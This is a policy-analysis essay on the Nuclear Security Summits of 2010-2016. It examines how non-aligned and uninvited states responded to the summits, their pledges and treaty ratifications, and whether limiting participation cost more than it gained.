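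Some governments later dropped their pledges. In 2012 Germany led a statement on the security of radioactive sources. The United States led a successor statement in 2014, which set a 2016 deadline for securing the most dangerous sources. Nine of the 2012 signatories did not sign the new statement. They were Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Finland, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. Cann and colleagues found the reasons for such changes unclear. The deadline may have deterred some of the nine. Non-aligned suspicion is a poor explanation for the whole group, since four of the countries are European.

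Specialists who followed the pledges complained mostly that they were too weak. Cann, Davenport and Williams (2014), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, wrote that caveats let states avoid specific commitments, and that many joint statements lacked the structure and accountability needed for lasting improvements. Because governments chose which groups to join, the less motivated could "fall through the cracks". The leaders' communiqués stressed voluntary action and national law, which supports this criticism better than the complaint about coercion. But even a pledge too weak to change what its signatories do can embarrass the countries that didn't sign.

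### Monitoring, assurances and forensics

Participants quickly resisted proposals that looked intrusive. According to Nayan, the monitoring of nuclear facilities apparently became so contentious at one sherpa meeting that the whole summit process seemed in danger of derailing. He blamed a growing lack of trust, and warned that trying to impose enforcement on states could reopen the divide between developed and developing countries. He advised the organisers to learn from the IAEA's voluntary reviews.

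The 2014 pledge took a similar approach. It cited the IAEA's review missions as an example of peer review, and the White House later described these reviews as voluntary. In the year to June 2014, the agency's reviewers visited Australia, South Korea and the United States. Indonesia, which did not sign the pledge, was due to receive them in the second half of 2014, so a state could decline to sign and still accept outside review.

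International "assurances" were a milder idea. A government would give others enough information to believe that its nuclear material was safe, without revealing sensitive security details. It might publish its regulations or an edited summary of a peer review. But this could still turn a domestic responsibility into something a country had to prove to foreigners. The leaders did not use the word in the Obama administration's *Joint Statement—Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016). They referred instead to security measures that a state might "choose" to take openly, as far as its circumstances and the need for secrecy allowed, and said that these helped to build confidence. This careful wording suggests that some participants would not accept a duty to reassure others.

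No such duty has developed since then either. In its 2023 index, NTI found that scores for international assurances had fallen in 21 countries with nuclear facilities and risen in only seven.

Nuclear forensics means analysing material seized by police or customs to find out where it came from. Nayan reports that Pakistan strongly resisted including it in the 2010 summit's documents, while other countries supported it. He does not give Pakistan's reasons, but mentions a belief among Indian strategists that Pakistan could be the main source of nuclear items for terrorists. A country under such suspicion might well worry about who would do the analysis and how they would use the result.

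Pakistan lost the argument over whether the summits should deal with forensics. The leaders called for better forensics in 2010, and 24 participants, including the non-aligned members Algeria, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia and Morocco, signed a Dutch-led pledge on it in 2014. The pledge led to an online forum for experts, a lexicon of more than 300 terms, a training course and a collection of methods that governments and laboratories use, which the organisers shared without judging them. Pakistan did not sign the pledge and did not have to take part in this work.

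### Indonesia's model law

Indonesia led a pledge that asked for changes in national law but worried the sceptics much less. At Seoul it proposed a kit for governments that wanted to write or improve their nuclear security legislation, which it drew up with VERTIC, a non-profit that helps countries carry out international agreements. They sent a draft to the signatories and international organisations in August 2013, took comments until the end of the year and finished the kit before the summit in The Hague.

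The kit contains a model law that a country can adapt or compare with its existing laws. The model law covers the regulator, physical protection, transport, offences and penalties, and draws on the treaties and the IAEA's guidance. Countries outside the summits can also use the kit, which came out in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. By March 2015 more than a dozen countries had asked VERTIC to check their laws. Common problems were inconsistent definitions and a failure to cover all the relevant agreements.

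Support for the kit grew from 19 states in 2012 to 29 in 2014, when Brazil and Singapore joined. Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Singapore all backed it but stayed out of INFCIRC/869, even though a national law binds a country's nuclear operators far more firmly than any summit pledge. Their caution therefore can't have been about legal rules as such. They may have preferred the kit because a developing country led it, each government chose its own wording, and no one had to accept foreign reviewers.

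### Who stayed out

The sixteen participants that signed the 2016 statement "In Larger Security" are a useful group to check because they called for disarmament alongside nuclear security, and many were wary of how the nuclear powers ran the summits. Malin's post of April 2016 lists nine of them that had not joined INFCIRC/869 and six that had not ratified the Amendment. Five countries were on both lists. The table shows the ten on at least one.

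| State | Subscribed to INFCIRC/869 | Ratified the Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | no | 2011 |
| Brazil | no | 2022 |
| Egypt | no | no |
| Indonesia | no | 2010 |
| Malaysia | no | no |
| Nigeria | no | 2007 |
| Philippines | yes, 2014 | 2021 |
| Singapore | no | 2014 |
| South Africa | no | 2024 |
| Thailand | no | 2018 |

The other six, Algeria, Chile, Kazakhstan, Mexico, New Zealand and Vietnam, had joined both by the time of the last summit.

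The dates for the Amendment come from the Dutch government's list as it stood in May 2026, and South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) confirms its own country's date in *South Africa deposits Instrument of Acceptance of the Amendment to the Convention* (2024). Whether any of the nine subscribed to INFCIRC/869 is slightly less certain. None of them appears on the IAEA's page for the pledge, *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014), or in *Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*, a list that the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a professional body, still had online in November 2026. Both sources also omit Jordan, China and India, which did subscribe, so they could have missed a later subscriber.

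Four of the six states outside the Amendment in 2016 have since ratified it, but there is no sign that any of the nine outside INFCIRC/869 has subscribed to it. Seven of those nine therefore now have a legal duty to protect their nuclear material but have never signed the voluntary pledge to follow the IAEA's advice on how to do it. This fits much better with the position non-aligned leaders took in 2009, that binding rules should come from negotiations open to everyone, than with a simple wish to avoid obligations.

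Other explanations are possible. The Amendment is less detailed than the IAEA's recommendations, parties can opt out of its dispute procedures, and South Africa has not yet filed its required report. A government may also see little point in subscribing to a pledge from summits that ended a decade ago. The principle also doesn't explain why Egypt and Malaysia have accepted neither the treaty nor the pledge.

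South Africa attended the first conference of the Amendment's parties in 2022 as an observer and ratified the Amendment two years later. It can take part as a full member in the second conference, which the IAEA plans to hold in Vienna in April 2027.

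## Did non-aligned governments object as a bloc?

The Non-Aligned Movement developed a common position on nuclear security, but there is no sign that it ever took one on the summits. Nayan found none in March 2012, ten days before the Seoul summit opened, and added that even the phrase "nuclear terrorism" was missing from documents from the movement's own summits. Members also differed among themselves throughout the dispute. For example, South Africa has ratified the Amendment to the physical protection convention and Egypt has not, though both signed the same statements on disarmament.

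### Who attended

Seventeen of the movement's 118 members attended the 2010 summit in Washington: Algeria, Chile, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia, Morocco, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Azerbaijan and Gabon joined them at the 2012 summit, bringing the number to nineteen.

The 17 member states at the summit were only 14% of the movement's membership but 36% of the 47 delegations. Another seven delegations came from observers, countries that often work with the movement without joining it: Argentina, Armenia, Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Mexico and Ukraine. Members and observers together made up just over half of the delegations.

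A group of that size could have had considerable influence over texts that needed everyone's consent. According to Nayan, the seventeen made no joint proposal, and the observers did not work with them. They could easily have coordinated, since Egypt chaired the movement at the time.

Their later actions were just as mixed. By late 2011, eight of the seventeen had joined the Amendment. Egypt supported the idea of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary partnership, but was not among its 82 partners. The partners did include Afghanistan and Belarus, which Washington had not invited to the summit. Seven of the eight summit participants that had not endorsed the IAEA's optional code of conduct for radioactive sources were non-aligned. But many of the movement's members outside the summit had endorsed the code, so staying out was not the movement's policy.

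### The movement's texts

The non-aligned leaders meet roughly every three years and adopt a long document of common positions. Ministers adopt similar ones in between.

| Meeting | Wording on nuclear security |
|---|---|
| Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, July 2009 | Asks for stronger rules on radiological safety and on the safety and security of transport |
| Bali, Indonesia, May 2011 | Repeats this |
| Tehran, Iran, August 2012 | Adds that states have primary responsibility, that security must not be a pretext for restrictions, and that the IAEA is the only UN-system body with the mandate and expertise |
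| Margarita, Venezuela, September 2016 | Repeats the Tehran additions |
| Kampala, Uganda, January 2024 | Drops the word "primary"; condemns all attacks on nuclear facilities |

The main change in the movement's position came between its Bali and Tehran meetings. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Final Document* (2011) covered radiological safety and transport but not who was responsible for nuclear security in general. Fifteen months later, the Non-Aligned Movement (2012) addressed that question in some detail. Leaders declared that measures to strengthen safety and security must not become "a pretext or leverage" for restricting developing countries' peaceful nuclear programmes. They also said that, of all the intergovernmental bodies in the UN system, only the IAEA had the remit and the knowledge to handle the technical side of both.

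The Fukushima accident is at least as likely an explanation for the three Tehran additions as the Seoul summit, held five months before them. All three cover safety as well as security, and the passages around them are about accidents: warning other countries quickly, preparing for emergencies and training people to respond. The ministers had met in Bali only ten weeks after Fukushima, which may have been too soon to agree on new language.

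The sentence about the IAEA was not necessarily a rebuke either. The summits were outside the UN system, but their participants had just met in Seoul and affirmed the agency's "central role", so Egypt and Indonesia could accept both texts without contradicting themselves.

Iran's influence as host is clearer in a paragraph about reactor fuel. In Bali, ministers had defended the right to use nuclear science peacefully "in all its aspects". In Tehran, leaders added a right to "a full national nuclear fuel cycle", which would include the enrichment that the Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend. They also noted two disarmament conferences Iran had held. The first, on the theme "Nuclear Energy for everyone, Nuclear Weapon for no one", opened on 17 April 2010, four days after the Washington summit closed.

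Iran chaired the movement for the next four years and handed over to Venezuela in September 2016 (Timossi, *Summit of the Non-Aligned Movement reaffirms its even greater relevance today*). Iran was therefore coordinating the movement during the summits in The Hague and Washington, to which the hosts had refused to invite it. Venezuela, the next chair, had objected in Vienna to the first summit. If most members had wanted to condemn the summits, this was the time to do it. Instead, the Non-Aligned Movement (2016) repeated the Tehran wording. None of the paragraphs on nuclear security in the 2012, 2016 or 2024 documents mentions the summits.

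The movement usually names what it objects to. In Tehran, its leaders criticised NATO's Strategic Concept and the US Nuclear Posture Review. In Bali and Margarita, it discussed Resolution 1540 and warned the Security Council against deciding what laws states must pass. It probably refrained from criticising the summits in this way because it works by consensus and nineteen members, including some of its most influential, had been attending them.

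Nayan's remark about the missing phrase "nuclear terrorism" also needs qualifying. In Bali, ministers supported international efforts to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, wanted the UN to lead those efforts, and said eliminating the weapons altogether was the most effective way to do so. Leaders repeated this in 2016. The "In Larger Security" statements by Brazil and its partners made much the same argument and so brought an established non-aligned position into the summits, although several of these countries were not members of the movement.

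The Non-Aligned Movement (2024) made two further changes. Leaders now said simply that "responsibility" for safety and security rests with individual states, which is closer to the Group of 77's claim that security is each state's exclusive responsibility, though this may only be a drafting change. Two years after Russia seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, they also condemned all attacks on nuclear facilities, without naming an attacker in that paragraph. They reaffirmed the decisions of earlier summits, including the 2019 Baku summit. Ministers met in October 2025 to review how members were carrying out the 2024 decisions, according to the Non-Aligned Movement's *Kampala Declaration* (2025).

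The Non-Aligned Movement acts as a bloc on disarmament. In a joint statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025, it called nuclear disarmament "the agreed highest priority" in the field and accused the nuclear powers of having "regressed". Its members had no similar agreement on whether the summits, where fifty governments discussed nuclear theft and sabotage, were a threat, an opportunity or not their concern.

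### Critics inside the summits

Brazil and Egypt were the most persistent critics among the participants. Both argued that the nuclear powers were neglecting their own arsenals, and both defended every country's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Both also had interests to protect. Egypt wanted pressure on Israel over its undeclared weapons and the freedom to buy reactors without new conditions. It was still willing to take practical help. Nayan lists Egypt among the countries working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs programmes to secure nuclear material abroad.

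Brazil enriches its own uranium and did not want closer inspection. Pretorius (2013) reports in *The 16th Non-Aligned Movement Summit* that Brazil and Argentina told the Nuclear Suppliers Group they would not sign the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections. The two countries already inspect each other's facilities, but Pretorius describes that arrangement as more limited. Brazil was asking the nuclear powers to be more open about their stocks while resisting greater openness at home. Its request could still be justified because its material was under IAEA safeguards and the weapons stocks were not.

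Indonesia and Malaysia shared many of these complaints but took a larger part in the practical work. Indonesia, which led the non-aligned working group on disarmament in 2011, used the summits to promote its model law. It also urged the IAEA to do more on nuclear security so that other bodies would not duplicate the agency's work. Malaysia backed the model law and joined the pledge on forensics. These projects offered both governments expertise, and Indonesia also gained some prestige from leading one that both rich and poor countries could support.

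According to Nayan, non-aligned participants also brought some of the summits' work to regional meetings and training that they led in South-East Asia and Latin America, which governments absent from Washington attended. This would have been difficult if the wider membership had been boycotting that work.

### India and Pakistan

At a summit, the leaders of India and Pakistan sat with those of the five recognised nuclear powers as partners in securing nuclear material. This was valuable to both governments because the NPT does not recognise their arsenals.

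India's stated principle is that nuclear security is a national responsibility, or "the domain of national action", as Kumaran (2024) put it in *IAEA Ministerial Conference on Nuclear Security (ICONS 2024) Statement of India*. Most of the speech listed India's credentials. India had placed 31 facilities under IAEA safeguards, contributed to the agency's Nuclear Security Fund and was a party to all 13 international agreements in the field. Its nuclear energy centre had agreements with 16 countries and organisations, and India wanted to focus on training for the Global South. It also planned to triple its nuclear power capacity by 2030. India wants foreign fuel and reactors despite staying outside the NPT, so it has good reason to advertise its record. However, NTI found that India has not filed its required report on national laws, which is inconsistent with the record presented in the speech.

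Pakistan wanted similar recognition but had more to fear from scrutiny. It lacked the kind of exemption from the export rules that India obtained in 2008. Nayan says that Indian strategists were suspicious of Pakistan and so were puzzled when India accepted that the 2010 summit would not target any particular country. That understanding allowed Pakistan to attend without becoming the subject of the meeting. Pakistan's resistance to forensics is also consistent with a fear of scrutiny.

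### Iran and Cuba

Iran and Cuba objected to the summits on the principle that a selective group should not make rules for everyone. Iran also had a practical reason to object, because the Security Council, the most powerful such group, had imposed sanctions on it. Pretorius describes how Iran used the 2012 non-aligned summit to present its nuclear programme as benign and to show that the West had failed to isolate it. But Iran was not invited to Washington, which suggested that it was isolated. Despite Iran's objections, its delegate had acknowledged in Vienna in 2010 that nuclear security was a global problem.

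Cuba's quarrel was with the United States, whose trade embargo the non-aligned leaders had condemned in a special declaration in 2009. Endorsing an American guest list that left Cuba out would have been awkward for its government. Rules about guarding reactors would have had little effect on Cuba, which has no nuclear power station, and it was willing to work on nuclear security at the IAEA.

### Africa's six

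Six African states took part in The Hague: Algeria, Egypt, Gabon, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa. *Africa and the geopolitics of global nuclear security governance* (In On Africa, 2014) contrasts this with the 27 African governments at an NPT meeting that May and the 43 at a conference in Mexico on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. The article infers that African leaders cared more about disarmament, and raises the question of whether complacency or resentment kept the others away from the summit.

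The comparison is unfair because African governments could send delegations to the other meetings without an invitation from the United States or the Netherlands. Only six attended the summit because the hosts had invited so few. The article itself says it was unclear whether more than six were invited.

The six that did attend are better evidence, and they took different positions. Of the six, only Algeria and Morocco signed the 2014 implementation pledge. Algeria also joined Egypt and South Africa in signing that year's disarmament statement, the first "In Larger Security". Morocco signed several of the practical pledges but did not join the disarmament group. Gabon and Nigeria signed neither the implementation pledge nor the disarmament statement, but both sent their presidents to The Hague.

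South Africa's foreign minister, Maite Nkoana-Mashabane, described the participants as a "self-selected" group, though her country had attended every summit. South Africa wanted to defend its stock of highly enriched uranium and become a competitive nuclear exporter. Although it disliked the summits as a forum, it still did useful security work, such as recovering and storing used radioactive sources from other African countries, which it reported to the 2014 summit.

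### When a principle is also leverage

The principles are more than a pretext. Pretorius argues, with two examples, that the non-aligned position has influenced export rules through South Africa, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

When the United States wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rules, South Africa and other non-nuclear states insisted that India separate its civilian and military programmes, accept an IAEA safeguards agreement and declare a moratorium on nuclear tests. The non-aligned states had opposed such exceptions at NPT review conferences, and South Africa held to that position even though India was also a member of the Non-Aligned Movement.

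The second dispute was over whether to make the Additional Protocol a condition of supply. Other members of the group were ready to exempt Brazil and Argentina because of their mutual inspections. South Africa alone objected, and negotiated a text that would extend the exemption equally to other countries with regional arrangements, without making the rule stricter.

Pretorius is sympathetic to the movement and sees it as a voice of reason in both cases. A less generous reading is that South Africa gained bargaining power by saying it could not get more than a hundred absent governments to accept a deal. Both readings can be true. An appeal to the movement's principles worked because the other suppliers believed South Africa would have to answer for the result. At the summits, nobody used the non-aligned position in the same organised way, although members and observers made up half the participants.

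### Did an invitation soften the criticism?

Matchett compared the non-aligned states that Washington had invited with those it had not, and found "a sharp divide". Egypt and Brazil, her examples of the first group, avoided strong criticism of the summits, while uninvited states led it. (Brazil is an observer rather than a member, but that makes little difference to the argument.)

The 2010 debate in Vienna fits her description well. None of the five states that objected to mentioning the Washington summit had been invited to it, while Egypt, Brazil and Indonesia said nothing on that point.

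Her contrast is less accurate for criticism of what the summits did. Brazil and Egypt complained openly that the summits neglected disarmament, and South Africa's foreign minister said the meetings should "wrap up". The uninvited governments mostly disputed the summits' right to speak for others, while the invited ones mostly criticized the agenda. A government that had helped draft the communiqué would have embarrassed its own leader by calling it illegitimate.

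Attending the summits may have softened some governments' objections, since their officials spent months negotiating the text and those that disliked the outcome could publish their own joint statement. But Washington may also have invited governments that were already friendlier. Iran, Cuba and Venezuela had been on bad terms with the United States long before the first summit invitations, and would probably have criticised an American initiative whether or not they attended.

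The organisers considered more than friendship when choosing guests. They wanted some "ideological diversity" and invited Algeria, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa. They left out Afghanistan, Bangladesh and Iraq, although Nayan points out that all three were working closely with the United States. These three did not join the protest in Vienna. Only five of the movement's approximately one hundred uninvited members did, so being left out was not enough to make a government object publicly.

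There is no clear case of a government that criticised the summits, received an invitation and then fell silent, which would be the best test of whether being invited mattered. Azerbaijan and Gabon joined in 2012, but neither had been among the objectors in 2010. Russia defended the summit in 2010 but denounced the process in 2014, when it was still invited but its relations with Washington had collapsed. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case and Russia is not non-aligned, but it suggests that a government's wider relationship with the United States could matter more than an invitation.

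A similar caution applies to India outside the summits. In June 2011 it was one of eleven non-aligned members of the IAEA Board that abstained when the Board found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Tough Choices Facing the IAEA and the Non-Aligned Movement* (2011) treated India's abstention as a poor return for the deal that had opened nuclear trade to it. The abstainers had several reasons, including distrust of American intelligence and anger at Israel's 2007 air strike on the Syrian site, and favours from Washington did not outweigh them.

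On balance, the United States' choice of guests probably explains why the harshest critics were all outside the summits, and attendance helps to explain why Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia did not criticise them as harshly. Matchett's comparison cannot separate the effects of selection and attendance, since the United States did not invite countries at random.

### What governments said in public

Public statements are a much better guide to what a government was willing to defend in front of others than to how suspicious it was. According to a leaked cable, an Egyptian official privately welcomed the American emphasis on security in January 2010, but by April Egypt was publicly warning against unjustified restrictions. The official may have been polite to a visitor, or his ministry may have wanted to reassure other non-aligned states. Some senior South Africans, by contrast, were harsher about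 American motives in private than their government was in its speeches.

Support for the summits is also hard to interpret. If Holgate was right that most participants did not really believe in the threat of nuclear terrorism, their signatures are weak evidence of conviction, just as Cuba's protest is weak evidence of the whole movement's views.

Ratifications, reactor conversions and requests for IAEA reviewers take more effort than speeches and are therefore better evidence of a government's position, although a government can be slow to ratify a treaty because its parliament is busy. For most of the uninvited members, there is not even a speech as evidence. Some may have resented the summits, but others had no reactor, no HEU and no particular reason to care.

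## Did leaving most states out cost more than it gained?

From 2014 onwards, summit participants offered many of their joint pledges to every member of the IAEA, but hardly any uninvited government signed. This is the most measurable drawback of restricting invitations. The gains to weigh against it are the uranium that governments removed, the promises they kept and the treaty they ratified. Some of this would have happened without any summit, and some could have happened at a summit open to more states.

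### What the summits achieved

Governments removed a substantial amount of dangerous material during the summit years, though the counts vary. Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, wrote that more than three tonnes had been moved to secure storage in the United States or Russia. Matchett's figure, more than 1,500 kilograms, is about half that. Tobey, a senior official in the American nuclear security programmes until 2009, also counted 13 countries, plus Taiwan, that had got rid of their HEU. Obama counted 12, according to The Washington Times (2016), and Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, counted 15. Laura Holgate's count of 17 is the highest, but it may include countries that still had some HEU, because the Obama administration's list of 17 covered countries that had removed material or reduced their use of HEU.

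The participants also kept most of their early promises. Findlay reports that they had fulfilled about 80% of the 67 national pledges of 2010 by the Seoul summit, and over 90% by the end of 2013. That is a very good record for voluntary promises, but each government chose its own pledges, and a cautious government would have promised what it already planned to do. Totals for all four summits are less informative because the counts differ widely. Tobey counted nearly 300 national commitments, while Holgate's 2026 article *The Nuclear Security Summits* gives 935.

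Holgate also writes that ratifications of the Amendment to the physical protection convention quadrupled after 2009, and credits the visibility that the summits gave it. Much of this increase came from outside the summits. When the Amendment reached the required 102 ratifications in April 2016, six of the 53 summit participants had not ratified it, so at least 55 ratifications came from elsewhere, nearly all from states that Washington had left out. Any objections those governments had to the guest list did not stop them from joining the treaty that the summits were promoting.

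### What would probably have happened anyway

The removals began long before the summits. According to Tobey, by the end of 2008 American programmes had helped convert 52 research reactors in 30 countries and had moved nearly two tonnes of material to safer storage. They had also finished security upgrades at 148 Russian weapons and material sites, many under a deadline that George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had agreed on in 2005 without inviting any other country.

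NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026) counts 25 countries that have given up all their HEU or separated plutonium in the past two decades. If 13 to 15 did so during the summit years and two or three did so later, seven to ten must have done so in the four years or so before the first summit. That is about two countries a year both before and during the summits. The comparison is rough, since the sources may count slightly differently, but it shows no sign of a dramatic acceleration. Reactor conversions slowed, from 18 in the five years before 2009 to nine in the five years after, partly because the remaining reactors were technically harder to convert.

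Removals slowed sharply after the summits ended. Neakrase found that only two countries had cleared out their material since 2016, presumably Ghana and Nigeria. The next was Venezuela, in 2026. Governments may have lost interest once their leaders stopped meeting, but the remaining cases may also have been harder. Findlay had already warned in 2014 that the summits were picking "low-hanging fruit", and most of the countries that still have HEU want to keep it.

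The evidence from individual countries is mixed. Ukraine supplied about half of the 480 kilograms of civilian HEU removed between the first two summits, and Findlay thinks only the United States could have arranged that removal. Obama credited the 2010 summit with Ukraine's decision to give up the material. Findlay thinks Sweden would probably have given up its HEU anyway, and that American pressure might even have been counterproductive. Canada resisted pressure to promise a quick end to the use of HEU in making isotopes. Austria, which was never invited, was one of seven countries that had given up all or almost all of their HEU by January 2014.

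Tobey explains that many projects were awaiting final approval in 2010, mainly for bureaucratic reasons, and that officials hurried them through so that their leaders would have something to announce. If so, the summits mostly made decisions happen sooner. That could matter a great deal, as it did in Ukraine, which gave up its uranium two years before the war. This supports setting deadlines and involving national leaders, but it offers little reason for or against inviting Portugal.

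### Outsiders and the summit pledges

Matchett reported in October 2018 that only one of three major pledges put before the IAEA as information circulars had been signed by any state excluded from the summits. The pledge most closely associated with the summits, which also had the best-documented recruitment drive, had done worst. She does not name that pledge, but the description fits INFCIRC/869, the promise to meet the intent of the agency's security recommendations. Officials involved with it reported that "there clearly has been hesitation by some countries" because of where it came from.

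The position has improved only slightly since then. The table covers four of the eleven summit circulars.

| Circular | Subject | Original signatories | Participants that joined later | Excluded states that joined later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/869 | Following IAEA guidance | 35 | 4 | 0 | 39 |
| INFCIRC/908 | Insider threats | 27 | 6 | 3 | 36 |
| INFCIRC/910 | Radioactive sources | 28 | 1 | 2 | 31 |
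| INFCIRC/912 | Reducing civilian HEU | 21 | 1 | 1 | 23 |

The subscribers' names come from four IAEA records: *Strengthening of Nuclear Security Implementation*, *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats*, *Joint Statement on Strengthening the Security of High Activity Sealed Radioactive Sources* and *Joint Statement on Minimising and Eliminating the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium*. The total for insider threats includes subscribers up to September 2024. Later lists kept by the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) show no further subscribers to the statements on nuclear security implementation (WINS), radioactive sources (WINS, *Radioactive Source Security*) or highly enriched uranium (WINS, *Minimising the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium*).

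Slovenia, Slovakia, Luxembourg and Paraguay are the only excluded states in the table. None of the four belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, and only Paraguay is a developing country. Luxembourg's letter joining two of the circulars became public two weeks after Matchett's article.

Summit participants also rarely signed late, but they did so much more often than other IAEA members. Across the four circulars, participants that had not signed at the outset could have signed later in 101 cases and did so in 12. The 115 IAEA members outside the summits could have signed later in 460 cases and did so in six.

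Uninvited states may have had reasons other than resentment for not joining the pledges. A government with no reactor has little use for a pledge about reactor staff or HEU. But nearly every country has radioactive sources, and only Slovenia and Luxembourg joined the circular on those from outside the summits. Many uninvited non-aligned states had endorsed the IAEA's own voluntary code on the same subject. They may have thought the code was enough, but their willingness to endorse it supports the officials who blamed the pledges' origin in the summits.

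Malaysia's choices suggest that the content of the pledges mattered as well. In a single letter in February 2018, it signed up to the principles of the Nuclear Security Contact Group and seven of the summit pledges, including those on insider threats, radioactive sources and HEU. It did not join INFCIRC/869, which had the same American origins.

The pledge on insider threats has done best among states outside the summits, and its sponsors have promoted it hardest. Belgium and the United States run the INFCIRC/908 International Working Group, which holds training courses and workshops, and a symposium in March 2024 drew participants from more than 50 countries, according to Neakrase. American and Belgian officials pressed other governments to subscribe at the IAEA's conference that May (NNSA, *The U.S. and Belgium advance insider threat mitigation at IAEA conference*, 2024). The group has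 activities planned until 2027 (Noonan and Landers, *Advancing INFCIRC/908 Insider Threat Mitigation International Working Group*, 2026). Its newsletter, *Know Your Insiders* (2021), traces the pledge to an IAEA conference in December 2016 and does not mention the summits. To join, a government informs the American mission in Vienna and then writes to the IAEA. The first step may put off a government that already regards the subject as an American project.

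Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, calls most of the eleven circulars dormant and says that only the insider pledge had gained a new country in five years. The participants' interest had therefore faded too, so an excluded state that declined to sign a circular was often declining something the states that wrote it no longer promoted.

### Norway drops the summit label

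Norway, which had led the pledge on HEU, held an international meeting on the subject in June 2018 and presented it as separate from the summits. According to Matchett, it did so partly to avoid criticism. The foreign minister wrote to potential participants that attending should not be linked to accepting all the principles in INFCIRC/912.

With this separation, Norway was partly restoring the meetings' older identity, since NTI traces them to 2006, four years before the first summit. The fourth meeting, held in March 2026 with the IAEA as partner, attracted about 70 people from 20 countries.

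The new label did not bring more states into INFCIRC/912, the HEU pledge. Only Malaysia and Luxembourg joined after its launch, and both had written to the agency before the 2018 meeting. Norway had not made signing a condition of attendance, so this was hardly a failure by the meeting's own aims. But it suggests that removing the summits' name was not enough to make their pledges attractive. Venezuela, which had protested in Vienna against the first summit and has never joined the HEU pledge, still gave up its HEU shortly after the 2026 meeting.

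### What would one more guest have added?

The 53 participants made up 32% of the IAEA's 168 members in 2016 and by their own estimate held almost 98% of the world's nuclear material. Holgate now says more than 98%, and specifies weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. That may still understate their share. The remaining 2% of the stocks Tobey cites for 2016 would be about 37 tonnes, but all the non-nuclear-weapon states together, including participants, held only about 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium by 2025. All the large owners of plutonium attended, and North Korea was the only nuclear-armed state missing.

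By this measure, inviting another state would have added almost nothing, but the same was true of most states that attended. Findlay cites a 2013 count in which only 22 participants had possessed at least a kilogram of HEU. A meeting of those 22 would have been close in size to the 25-state meeting that American officials first had in mind. The organisers invited another 31 for other reasons, such as regional and political balance, so the 98% figure does not explain why they stopped at 53.

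The figure is also relevant to only part of the agenda, because smugglers can take stolen uranium through countries that own none. Holgate herself argues that material is only as secure as "the weakest link" and that all countries must help to detect it. Venezuela was not publicly known to have any weapons-usable material before it shipped out the last of it. Iran, which the hosts also left out, later accumulated some 400 kilograms of HEU whose location and security were in doubt after the Israeli and American attacks of 2025. An invitation would probably not have changed Iran's enrichment policy, but the hosts could not have predicted from the stocks of 2010 where the danger would be fifteen years later.

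Holgate's estimate that about ten more states would have come allows a rough guess at the loss. Between 40% and 66% of participants originally signed each circular in the table. If the ten had signed at the same rate, each pledge would have started with four to seven more signatories, which is more than any has since gained from outside. The ten might have been more or less keen than average, but either way the loss was a few signatures on voluntary promises, and the resentment in Vienna probably did more harm.

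The excluded states could have done little to weaken the communiqué, which already needed every participant's consent and contained little that could be diluted further. At the closed Seoul summit, leaders urged "states in a position to do so" to speed up ratification of the Amendment, with 2014 as the target. A year later, ministers at the IAEA's open conference encouraged efforts to bring it into force "at the earliest possible date". Findlay compared the two texts and found the second only slightly more timid. The summit participants missed their 2014 target by two years.

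### Small meetings or open ones

Findlay accepts that exclusive groups trade legitimacy for efficiency and effectiveness. In his account, limiting the invitations made the participants more cohesive and made it easier for them to agree and to press one another for results. As host, the United States could also use its diplomats and money to make sure that governments kept their word, which the IAEA's Director General could not do.

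Tobey focuses mainly on leaders. Foreign presidents, he argues, wanted to be seen with Obama, who was extraordinarily popular in 2009, and did not want to arrive empty-handed. He doubts that joint pledges will have the same effect at meetings of lower-ranking officials. He also calls the summits "very large" and lists their size as a disadvantage, since giving each head of delegation ten minutes to speak would have taken more than eight hours. Ten more delegations would have added an hour and forty minutes to a round of speeches that was already impractical.

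Another part of Tobey's argument weakens the case for excluding states. In trade or arms control, a government that acts alone may lose out to its rivals, so a small group has good reason to negotiate concessions among its members. In nuclear security, he points out, a state that guards its material better is safer whatever other states do. The summits therefore involved no exchange of concessions that additional participants could have disrupted.

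This supports Matchett's argument that the gift baskets had removed the main reason for a closed list. The summits' most substantial results did not need consensus. She recommends combining open membership with gift-basket pledges, and cites the Global Health Security Initiative, which she says lets willing states subscribe to a set of principles. Findlay also saw no reason in principle why an IAEA conference could not collect such pledges. An IAEA conference did so in 2024, when two joint statements on nuclear energy and security each attracted at least 25 endorsers.

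Open membership also has a poor record, however. The Nuclear Security Contact Group, which took over from the summits, welcomed every country that shared its goals, according to the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents. It struggled to keep senior officials interested and became dormant during the pandemic. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which states could join by endorsing its principles, had 85 partners in early 2014, far more than the summits. Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa were not among them, although all five had accepted invitations to the summits. These governments evidently valued attending a summit with Obama more than joining a group open to any state that endorsed its principles, and they might have valued the summits less if every government had been invited.

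Deciding which states to invite was a bigger difficulty than deciding how many. Iran might have been one of Holgate's ten, and it is hard to imagine Obama receiving its president in Washington in 2010, or Israel attending if he had. A condition of entry would have been easier to defend than a list of invitees. The hosts could, for example, have admitted any government that ratified the Amendment or gave up its HEU. An unwelcome government that met the condition would at least have made a real concession first.

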